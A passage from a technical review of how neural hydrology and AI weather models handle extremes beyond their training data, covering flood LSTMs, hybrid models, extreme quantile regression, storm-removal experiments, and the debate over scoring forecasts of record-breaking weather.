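But this does not justify predictions that hardly rise as rainfall increases. A flat response could be right if record rainfall readings were usually faulty, as with the buoy's heavy-tailed errors, but Baste and colleagues were asking what would happen if the rain really fell.

Their experiment has no observed floods to compare with the predictions, so they judged the models by how hydrologists expect a catchment to respond. They also changed only the rain among the weather inputs, and used rainfall estimates for single weather stations although the networks had trained on averages over whole catchments. With the recorded rain for the same 201 days, the LSTMs' typical error was 1.08 mm per day, against 1.22 for the hybrid. The experiment shows convincingly that the LSTMs' predictions level off, but not that the hybrid's would be accurate in a record storm.

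### Combining networks with hydrological models

The hybrid avoids a fixed ceiling because the LSTM sets 210 parameters each day instead of predicting the flow itself. Most of these parameters are for 16 copies of a conceptual model called HBV, which includes linear stores that release a share of their water each day. If the share is 30%, a store holding 100 mm releases 30 mm and one holding 200 mm releases 60 mm. The LSTM's outputs may stop changing in an extreme storm, which would keep the shares constant, but the flow would still increase with the stored water.

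This nearly proportional response is an assumption. If saturated ground makes the runoff coefficient rise sharply in a record storm, the hybrid will still predict too little flow.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) compares hybrid models with LSTMs on observed floods, using Frame and colleagues' method of leaving years with large floods out of the training data. The two performed similarly in most cases. In the most extreme cases, the hybr
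ids had slightly lower errors and predicted higher peaks.

Kratzert and colleagues wrote a year earlier that, as far as they knew, every attempt to add physics to a properly trained LSTM for river flow had made it worse. Frame and colleagues argue that a constraint can only reduce the range of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find. This is a strong argument against adding physics where data are plentiful. However, many functions can fit the training data equally well, and a physical constraint can exclude some that are implausible for storms beyond the record. The small advantage of hybrids in the most extreme cases is consistent with this.

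A physical model can also supply an input to the network. Martel, Arsenault and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the ability of LSTM-based hydrological models to simulate streamflow time series*, compared seven LSTM versions with HYDROTEL, a physically based model, on 88 catchments in Quebec. They wanted to simulate yearly peak flows, which engineers could use to estimate, for example, the 100-year flood. The best LSTM version took HYDROTEL's simulated flow and additional weather data as inputs, and used an attention mechanism, which lets a network give more weight to some days than to others.

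In the test period, this version predicted yearly peaks better than HYDROTEL in 73% of the catchments, and it did better on a general measure of flow predictions in 95%. Martel and colleagues had fitted HYDROTEL to the entire record, including the test period, which favoured it in the comparison. But the test period was only the last fifth of each record, at most about eight yearly peaks per catchment, and was not chosen to include large floods, so the result is better evidence about typical yearly peaks than about unprecedented ones.

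The LSTM's output is still bounded when HYDROTEL's simulated flow is an input, because that flow passes through the LSTM's gates. The network can therefore underestimate a record flood that HYDROTEL predicted. Martel and colleagues' network has further layers after the LSTM, but for a given catchment these layers receive only bounded signals and fixed catchment data, so their output is bounded too. A distribution fitted to underestimated peaks would also tend to have too light a tail, and so underestimate the 100-year flood.

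Martel and colleagues also added ten copies of each of the highest 1% of flows to the training data, which made the predictions worse than those of the basic LSTM. The copies contain no new information about how a catchment responds to heavier rain. Copying only high flows also makes them seem more likely for given weather than they are, much as a balanced medical sample exaggerates the risk of disease.

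*A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (Bertoli, Schröter and colleagues, 2026) combines boosted trees, which predict flow continuously, with a random forest trained specifically on peak flows, and applies the method to 857 catchments. A specialized model may well improve predictions of peaks within the range of the data, but a random forest that predicts peak flow directly can't predict a peak larger than any in its training data.

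### Predicting a high quantile

An engineer designing a dam usually needs to know a flow that the river is unlikely to exceed, which can be far above the conditional mean. One could train a network with the quantile loss to predict the 99.99% quantile of flow for given weather. But if the data contain only 5,000 comparable days, the expected number of days above that quantile is 0.5. The largest observed flow then minimizes the loss on those days, so this method cannot extrapolate.

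Extreme quantile regression divides the problem into two steps. First, a flexible model such as a neural network estimates an intermediate quantile, u(x), that the data can support, such as the 99% quantile given the weather x. The modeller then collects the flows that exceeded their own day's u(x) and fits a GPD to the excesses. The scale σ, and sometimes the shape γ, can also depend on x. If τ₀ is the intermediate level and τ the higher one, the formula that Engelke and colleagues give for extending a tail becomes

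Q(τ | x) ≈ u(x) + (σ(x)/γ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ − 1].

For γ = 0, the second term becomes σ(x) log((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)).

Suppose the 99% quantile for today's weather is 100 and the scale is 20. The 99.99% quantile has an exceedance probability 100 times smaller, so the ratio in the formula is 100. With a shape of 0, the 99.99% quantile is 100 + 20 × log 100, or about 192. With a shape of 0.2, it is 100 + 100 × (100^0.2 − 1), or about 251. The table gives the results for three levels.

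| Shape γ | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% quantile | 99.999% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 137 | 160 | 175 |
| 0 | 146 | 192 | 238 |
| 0.2 | 158 | 251 | 398 |

With a shape of −0.2, the flow cannot exceed 200. The rows differ by about 15% at the 99.9% level, but at the 99.999% level the last row is more than twice the first.

Even 10,000 comparable days, which provide 100 exceedances, may be too few to rule out any of the three tail shapes, because the standard error of the estimated shape parameter is about 0.1 when its true value is 0. Pooling exceedances from different weather conditions and rivers reduces this error, but only if their tails are similar.

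The largest floods may also have a different cause from the exceedances used to fit the tail. Martel and colleagues note that snowmelt causes most floods in Quebec's larger catchments, while others come from large storms that may not occur for years. A GPD fitted mostly to snowmelt floods could therefore extrapolate smoothly and still misestimate the size of a flood caused by a large rainstorm.

Pasche and Engelke (2024) applied extreme quantile regression to flood risk in the Aare catchment in Switzerland. They used a recurrent network, which processes days in sequence as an LSTM does, to forecast the flow that the river has a given small probability of exceeding the next day. Unlike a traditional 100-year flood level, which is fixed, this forecast changes with current conditions, so it can be used to issue warnings.

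The GPD extends the range of outcomes for given weather, but it does not solve the problem of weather more extreme than any in the record. If an LSTM with a ceiling supplies u(x) and σ(x), both will level off as the rain increases. Suppose u(x) levels off at 100, σ(x) levels off at 20, and the shape parameter is 0. The 99.99% quantile can then be 192, well above the ceiling for u(x), but it will be no higher for 600 mm of rain than for 300 mm.

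Such forecasts are also hard to check. If the true shape in the example is 0, then 10,000 comparable days should include about five flows above 160, one above 192 and 0.05 above 251. A forecaster who chose 160 would probably discover that it was too low, but one who chose 251 would probably see no exceedances, which is little evidence that it was too high, because even the correct value of 192 has a 37% chance of none. If the comparable days are the wettest 0.5%, a single river provides fewer than two a year, so collecting 10,000 would take more than 5,000 years.

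## Weather models trained without the strongest hurricanes

Researchers usually have to wait for a very rare event to check a forecast of it. They can avoid the wait with a removal experiment, in which they delete the strongest events from the training data, train a model on the rest, and test it on real events as strong as the deleted ones. Frame and colleagues did this with flood years, but a flood that was unprecedented for one river could still be ordinary for another river in their training data.

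In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model can forecast a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the model's training data. To do this, they removed strong tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific) from that data.

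### Removing the strong storms

Their model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5, the highest category. They prepared five training sets.

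| Training set | Snapshots removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics |
| Random | The same number, but none with a strong storm |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

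The second set lost a quarter of its snapshots. The random set lost just as many, so it tests whether less data alone makes the forecasts worse. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, with different random starting weights. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

They tested the networks on the 20 storms that reached Category 5 in ERA5 between 2018 and 2023. Each network started from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather, so every training set produced 255 forecasts per storm from each starting time.

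### Forecasts of Category 5 storms

In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. The networks trained on the full and random sets predicted this strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecasts of its central pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on these networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and would have had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

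The results were similar across all 20 storms. If the forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted some of the strengthening on the first day but very little after that. If it began a day after, they predicted that the storm would weaken towards pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

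The problem did not show up in the usual accuracy measures. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. They also predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well, because the large-scale winds that steer a storm are not rare.

The experiment is a demanding test of extrapolation because it removed Category 3 and 4 storms as well as Category 5. A real record-breaking storm might exceed earlier ones by much less. The way Sun and colleagues removed the data may also have contributed to the failure. Part of the training used the next two time steps, so they also deleted the two snapshots before each snapshot of a strong storm. The remaining data therefore contained no snapshot of a storm that would strengthen past 988 hPa within the next 12 hours. A network could learn that storms near 988 hPa stop strengthening,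 which was true of its training data only because of the deletions. A short historical record has no such deletions, although its strongest storm did stop strengthening at the record intensity.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way. They leave open whether models can learn some other extremes from weaker examples.

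### Strong storms in another ocean

The training set without strong tropical storms still contained many higher-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks forecast tropical ones. Higher-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. The relation between pressure and wind also differs between the two types.

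Training on strong tropical storms from a different ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Pacific storms predicted that all 13 Pacific test storms would strengthen, and many of their forecasts were for pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of those storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full set. The networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also forecast Atlantic storms much better than those trained without any strong storms. Both groups may have fallen short of the networks trained on the full set because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

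In later work, Sun and colleagues call this transfer "translocation". A model translocates if it forecasts a strong Atlantic storm using what it learned from strong Pacific storms, and extrapolates if it has to infer the behaviour of strong storms from weak ones. Translocation can work if similar weather develops in a similar way in both places. Even then, the network might not have translocated, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location and it could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

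### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same distinction explains a successful forecast of a real rainfall record. On 16 April 2024, rainfall over a 100 km square around Dubai averaged 60 mm in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest value there between 1979 and 2020 was 33 mm. Using a generalized Pareto distribution, the paper estimates a return period of about 154 years for such rain, with a 90% interval from 38 to about 140,000 years.

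Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted rainfall peaks above 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the timing and location but only about 25 mm of rain five days ahead. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also forecast the event well.

Sun and colleagues searched the training data for similar storms elsewhere to find where the AI models could have learned about such heavy rain. Dubai's rain came from an extratropical cyclone, a storm that forms where warm and cold air meet. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north that produced as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

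The researchers then continued GraphCast's training on altered data, in which they capped rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours. They left the data for Dubai unchanged. The new model's rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, though the model still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly. Its global accuracy in 72 test forecasts hardly changed.

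Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast relied on translocation. The experiment shows that changing the data for other regions changes the forecast for Dubai. But capping rainfall, unlike removing storms, trains the model on false values. If GraphCast had learned a general rule for converting moisture and wind into rain, partly from weaker storms, training it on artificially low rainfall would damage that rule as well. The lower forecast therefore doesn't rule out extrapolation. A removal experiment would be better evidence, but Sun and colleagues considered retraining GraphCast from scratch too expensive.

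The study also measured how sensitive the predicted rain over Dubai was to inputs elsewhere. GraphCast and AIFS used information from distant regions, even for a forecast only six hours ahead. The study notes that this shows what information the models can use, but not where they learned to predict heavy rain.

### Underestimating familiar extremes

GraphCast did much worse on five storms in 2020–2023 with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. Its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included similar storms with more rain. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence against extrapolation, since a model that underestimates extremes within its training range is unlikely to predict larger ones correctly.

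Part of the underestimate probably comes from uncertainty about where the rain will fall. Suppose a storm will drop 90 mm on one of three neighbouring towns and none on the other two, with each town equally likely to be hit. A model trained on squared error minimises its expected error by forecasting the conditional mean, which is 30 mm for every town, although no town will get that amount.

FuXi's results fit this explanation. Its forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm at five days to 44 mm at one day, when the location is less uncertain. If the rarity of such rain were the only problem, the shorter lead time should have helped less. Sun and colleagues also attribute the smoothing to neural networks' tendency to learn large-scale patterns more easily than fine detail.

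### What counts as unprecedented

Whether Dubai's rain was outside the training distribution depends on the region used for comparison. The rainfall was far above the local record. The humidity and the northward wind were each within their local ranges, but together they carried more moisture north than at any time in the local training data. Among similar storms across the Northern Hemisphere, both the rainfall and the moisture transport had precedents.

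Sun and colleagues therefore call the event a regional gray swan. A global gray swan would exceed every similar event in the training data, anywhere in the world. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, also cautions that a local record may not be unprecedented for a model trained on global data. A good forecast of a local record is therefore weak evidence of extrapolation unless someone has checked that the training data contain no comparable events elsewhere.

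This check requires judging which events are similar. Training on low pressure at higher latitudes did not prepare FourCastNet to forecast strong hurricanes, so matching a single variable is not enough. Sun and colleagues suggest that GraphCast may represent similar storms in different places with similar internal signals. If so, its forecast for Dubai could be a form of interpolation, even though the rainfall was a local record.

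### Track and intensity in newer models

FourCastNet and GraphCast each produce a single forecast from a given starting point. Newer models produce an ensemble of forecasts, which can include a strong storm as one possibility. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones of Category 1 or above.

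Each ensemble's score is the natural log of the probability density, estimated from its predicted storm positions, at the observed position. On 41 storms from 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN scored higher than the physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time, and DeepMind's older model GenCast did so 78% of the time. FGN's score was 0.93 higher on average, so it typically gave the observed position about 2.5 times the density (e^0.93). The advantage was smaller in an earlier comparison on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, where GenCast scored higher than the physics-based ensemble on 68% of storms and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

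The intensity forecasts were less impressive. FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times in 2025, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles also had too little spread. In many places, the strongest wind during a storm exceeded every forecast in the ensemble more often than it should have. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread at short and intermediate lead times.

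The weak winds may come from the training data rather than from a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, and a model that reproduces ERA5 accurately will reproduce that error too. Both models trained mainly on ERA5, and their winds remained closer to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's more detailed operational data.

Better data on intensity may therefore help. WeatherNext Cyclones, a global AI model, also trains on a dedicated cyclone database. The paper introducing it, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, reports that it forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialized regional model with a much finer grid. The result suggests that a coarse grid alone doesn't prevent good intensity forecasts, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its database.

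Track forecasts can also fail when a storm takes an unusual path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did poorly on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Chalumeau and colleagues note that in another benchmark, TCBench, a physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested, though TCBench used different models and storms.

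Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove storms similar to their test cases from the training data, so their comparison mostly measures skill on the kinds of strong storms the models were trained on. They also selected storms known to have formed, so the results don't show how often the models would predict a cyclone that never appears. The track score leaves out ensemble members in which the tracking software could not find the storm.

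### Searching for an unprecedented storm

Giving more weight to rare events won't help if the training data contain none of the required strength. Researchers can instead try to create the missing events. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in September 2022. They looked for a small change to the weather two days earlier that would have sent a powerful storm to the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

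They used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network that corrects for processes the equations leave out. The search minimized

J = (h − g)² + α × (average squared change to the starting weather) + a penalty for abrupt changes in the first hour,

where h measures the pressure near Sandy's landfall point at the end of the forecast, g is a very low target, and α sets the cost of changing the starting weather. Because one can differentiate the whole model, each step of the search calculates which small changes would reduce J most and applies them. Hakim and Agrawal repeated this 1,000 times.

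The altered Fiona turned west and reached 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for the real Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of low pressure that merged with the hurricane. Four other hurricanes produced similar storms, with pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

The result depends on how much change the search allows. When Hakim and Agrawal made α, the penalty on the size of the change, five times as large, the storm's pressure fell only to 940 hPa. With no penalty, it fell to 896 hPa. They also compared the trough with weather balloon records. Its temperature fell to −22 °C, one degree below the record low at a station in Virginia for that date and time of day, so the storm required weather at or slightly beyond the limit of what observers have recorded.

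The search doesn't show how likely such a storm is. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same size, and none came close to the altered storm. This implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such random changes would produce it, but nobody knows whether real weather varies this way. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* quotes Lin and Emanuel, who introduced the term "gray swan" to climate science, arguing that predicting a gray swan is useful only if the prediction includes a probability.

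### Sampling rare events

Rare-event sampling can estimate the probability of an extreme event. It runs many simulations of a physics-based model, copies those that seem to be heading towards the extreme, and drops the others. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a simulation must pass three levels to reach it, with a 1 in 10 chance of passing each. Of 100 simulations, about 10 pass the first level. The researcher makes ten slightly different copies of each and gives every copy a tenth of the original's weight. After the researcher repeats this at the second level, about 10 simulations reach the extreme, with a combined weight of 1 in 1,000. An ordinary set of 100 simulations would have less than a 10% chance of containing the event at all.

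The difficult step is deciding which simulations to copy. Sun and colleagues suggest in their hurricane study that fast AI forecasts could guide this choice. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) combines rare-event sampling in the climate model PlaSim with an AI emulator, a fast network trained to imitate a climate model. The AI model only has to identify the more promising simulations, so it may be useful even if it underestimates the final intensity. If the researcher keeps track of the weights, a poor choice makes the estimated probability noisier but does not bias it.

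An AI emulator could also generate thousands of years of weather by itself, but its errors would then directly affect the extremes it simulates. If it cannot infer strong storms from weak ones, running it longer will not provide reliable information about storms stronger than those in its training data.

### Simulated storms as evidence

Storms made by either method inherit the errors of the model that produced them, so they are not independent observations. Suppose a disastrous storm has a true probability of 1 in 500 per year, but a climate model produces it only once in 2,000 years. A million simulated years would contain about 500 such storms, enough to estimate the model's probability to within about 5%. But that estimate would be about a quarter of the true value, and running more simulations would make it more precise without correcting the error.

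Hakim and Agrawal's model has a known error of this kind because its grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. For most of the forecast of the real Fiona, it gave pressures of around 985 to 990 hPa, when the observed values were about 930 to 935 hPa. The altered storm's 919 hPa is therefore not a reliable estimate of how strong such a storm could become. Versions with finer grids gave 927 and 929 hPa from the same starting weather. Hakim and Agrawal find this encouraging, but the versions have the same basic design and their corrections were trained on ERA5, so they may also share errors. Hakim and Agrawal recommend repeating the simulations in a detailed traditional model.

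Simulated storms can still add information that the weather record lacks. Scientists have tested the relationships in physical equations under many other conditions, and these relationships may hold in storms stronger than any observed. A purely statistical generator trained on the same record lacks this extra source of information. Sun and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that generative AI models can produce physically realistic extremes beyond their training data.

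A researcher could use the removal experiment to test whether simulated storms give a model useful information about real ones. They would add simulated storms to the training set without strong storms, retrain FourCastNet, and check whether its forecasts of the same 20 real Category 5 storms improved. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Hakim and Agrawal report such a test, though both suggest training AI models on synthetic extremes.

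## The dispute over AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Retraining a weather model without the strongest storms in its data takes a lot of computing. It takes less to test the model on record-breaking weather that occurred after its training data end. Physics-based forecasts did better in the first large test of this kind, but AI models mostly did better in later ones. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the forecasts and which data they treated as the actual weather.

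### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four give a single forecast instead of an ensemble. A record was any temperature or wind speed outside the range of ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These totals count each grid cell and each of two daily times separately.

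Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller typical temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models' forecasts were mostly too cool on record hot days and too warm on record cold days, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. They also forecast fewer records than occurred, while HRES forecast about the right number.

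Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data. In the University of Geneva's press release, *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang described "an implicit ceiling". Engelke, a co-author, said in a release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Zhang and colleagues inferred the ceiling from the pattern of errors, whereas the ceiling of an LSTM flood model follows from its equations. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether anything else could produce the same pattern.

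### A perfect forecast on record days

Suppose that, given everything known on Monday, Thursday's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A forecaster who must give one number and wants the smallest expected squared error will say 38. Over many such Thursdays, the errors average out to about zero.

The 16% of Thursdays that turned out hotter than 40 °C averaged about 41.1 °C, so the forecast looks 3.1 degrees too low on those days. It looks 4.7 degrees too low on days above 42 °C and 6.6 degrees too low on days above 44 °C. The apparent error grows almost linearly with the threshold, although the forecaster knew the exact distribution and would have forecast 45 °C if the evidence had pointed there.

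Judging forecasts only on the days when an extreme occurred gives forecasters a reason to predict extremes all the time. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017. If one forecaster said 41 °C every Thursday and another said 38 °C, their typical errors on Thursdays above 40 °C would be 0.9 and 3.2 degrees, respectively. Over all Thursdays, their typical errors would be 3.6 and 2.0 degrees.

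*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mean forecast will appear too low when it is compared only with outcomes above a threshold, and that this shortfall grows or stays the same as the threshold rises. The mean forecast averages over outcomes on both sides of the threshold, so discarding the lower ones leaves a group with a higher average. Raising the threshold discards the lowest of those that remain, so their average cannot fall. The proof holds for a fixed state of knowledge. Real data mix many situations, so the pattern may be less regular, but growing underprediction is not enough to show that a model's forecasts have a ceiling.

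Zhang and colleagues discuss the dilemma and report other checks. One measures, at different warning levels, what share of forecast records came true and what share of actual records the model forecast. HRES did better than GraphCast on this check for heat, cold and wind. Another check uses only cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record. Selecting cases by forecast rather than outcome avoids the dilemma, and HRES still had smaller errors.

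The dilemma also doesn't explain why HRES beat the AI models. A common explanation is that HRES is a single physical simulation, so it can land on 41 or 42, while a model trained on squared error stays near the mean of 38. But a simulation that lands high by chance does so just as often on Thursdays that stay cool. If X is a random draw from the correct distribution, independent of the outcome Y given what was known on Monday, then

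E[(X − Y)² | Y] = (38 − Y)² + 4,

where the 4 is the variance of the draw. On days above 40 °C, its typical error would be 3.8 degrees, compared with 3.2 for the mean. So a perfect single draw does worse than a perfect mean forecast even on record days.

HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It may have forecast extremes too often, used information that the AI models lacked, or benefited from the data used as ground truth. The AI models may also have fallen short of the ideal mean forecast.

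### Scores for extreme events

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examine how much the ranking depends on the score. Zhang also led the original study. Let x be the forecast, y the outcome and t a threshold such as the old record.

Outcome-weighted error is the average of (x − y)² over the cases in which y exceeds t. It ignores all other cases, so it doesn't penalize false alarms. The forecast that minimizes this error is the average of the outcomes above t, about 41.1 °C in the example, however unlikely such an outcome is.

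Threshold-weighted error, which Taggart proposed in 2022, includes every case but counts only the part of the squared error that concerns values above a threshold t. If the forecast x and the observation y both exceed t, the error is (x − y)². If only y exceeds t, the forecast missed a record and the error is (y − t)². If only x exceeds t, the forecast was a false alarm and the error is (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y). If neither exceeds t, the error is zero.

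This score rewards forecasting the conditional mean if it is above the threshold t, and any value up to t if it is not. It tends to favour cautious forecasts. With a threshold of 40 °C, forecasting 39 when the outcome is 41 gives a penalty of 1, but forecasting 41 when the outcome is 39 gives a penalty of 3.

The threshold-weighted CRPS evaluates a whole predictive distribution. CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score, and it is the same quantity that engression minimises in training. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, the threshold-weighted version is

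∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, over all z above t,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise. For a single z, the squared difference is known as the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a probability for a yes-or-no event. The ordinary CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all values of z, and the weighted version counts only those above t.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters do best on average by stating the true probabilities above the threshold t. This holds only if t is fixed in advance and the average includes the days without a record. In the example, a forecaster who states the full normal distribution has a loss of 0.01 on a day that stays below 40 °C, because the forecast gave a 16% chance of exceeding it, and 1.72 on a day that reaches 42 °C. A forecaster who is certain of 38 °C has a loss of 0 on the first day and 2 on the second.

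The table gives the average scores of three forecasts for these Thursdays, with a threshold of 40 °C. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Outcome-weighted error | Threshold-weighted error | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | 4.0 | 10.1 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 41 °C | 13.0 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| Full distribution | – | – | – | 0.15 |

A forecast of 41 °C has less than a tenth of the outcome-weighted error of a forecast of 38 °C, but its threshold-weighted error is larger by a similar factor.

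### Rankings that reverse with the score

Biegert and colleagues compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records set in 2022, using the same observations and records for all four. HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error for heat, cold and wind, as in the original study. But its threshold-weighted error was considerably higher than that of all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora's was generally the lowest.

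The counts of forecast heat records explain the reversal. The table gives them per 100 actual records, pooled over lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Miss rate | Share of forecasts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82% | 50% |

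HRES missed the fewest heat records, but it forecast about 50% more of them than occurred. The outcome-weighted error excludes false alarms, which made up 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error for heat. For every 100 cold or wind records that occurred, however, HRES forecast only 95 for cold and 99 for wind. It missed 49% of cold records and 62% of wind records, while the AI models missed 65% to 96%. Overforecasting can therefore explain part of HRES's advantage for heat, but not its advantage for cold or wind.

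Biegert and colleagues also separated the threshold-weighted error into how informative the forecasts were and how well calibrated they were. HRES, GraphCast and Aurora were about equally informative about extremes, while Pangu-Weather was consistently less so. The models differed mainly in calibration, which here means agreement with the conditional mean. HRES is a physical simulation and is not designed to forecast that mean, so its poor calibration is not necessarily a fault.

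One can also correct every model's calibration before scoring it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) turns each single forecast into a distribution, using the outcomes observed when the same model made similar forecasts. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must lead to a distribution shifted towards higher values. A model that always predicts half of the true departure from normal is not penalized, because the correction doubles its predicted departures, but a model with a hard ceiling is penalized because it gives the same forecast for a record and for a much larger record.

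In that study, which used forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models in most settings, including at thresholds for records. This is evidence against a hard ceiling, but not against a soft one that a correction could undo. The method fits its correction to the same data it scores, so it measures how informative a forecast could be after an ideal correction. A weather service would have to estimate the correction from past forecasts, which contain few record-breaking events.

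### Ensemble forecasts of record heat

An ensemble reduces the need for such corrections because it can keep a mean of 38 °C and still give 42 °C a realistic probability. But Zhang and colleagues expected ensemble AI models to have similar trouble with records, because these models learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast and FGN (also known as WeatherNext 2) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts of land temperature in 2022, from half a day to five days ahead, and defined records relative to 1979–2017. Because weather services rarely issue raw forecasts, they also included a version of the physics-based ensemble that was statistically corrected for each grid cell.

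When forecasting heat records three days ahead, FGN had a Brier score 24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. The statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%. The AI ensembles also scored better at every other lead time and in every region, although GenCast's advantage on records was close to zero in Australia.

In 39% to 45% of heat records, the temperature was above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN and 11% to 21% for GenCast. Some of these misses are unavoidable. In the Thursday example, all 50 members of a perfect ensemble would be below the actual temperature on 12% of days above 40 °C and on 60% of days above 42 °C. The measure also counts only cases where a record occurred, so it favours ensembles that forecast records too often. The statistically corrected ensemble did forecast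 too many, and its figure of 9% to 16% was about as low as FGN's.

The forecasts of London's record temperature on 19 July 2022 are a clear example of an overconfident physics-based ensemble. Four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts. A day and a half ahead, every member of the physics-based ensemble was below the temperature that occurred, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near it.

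### Records broken by a wide margin

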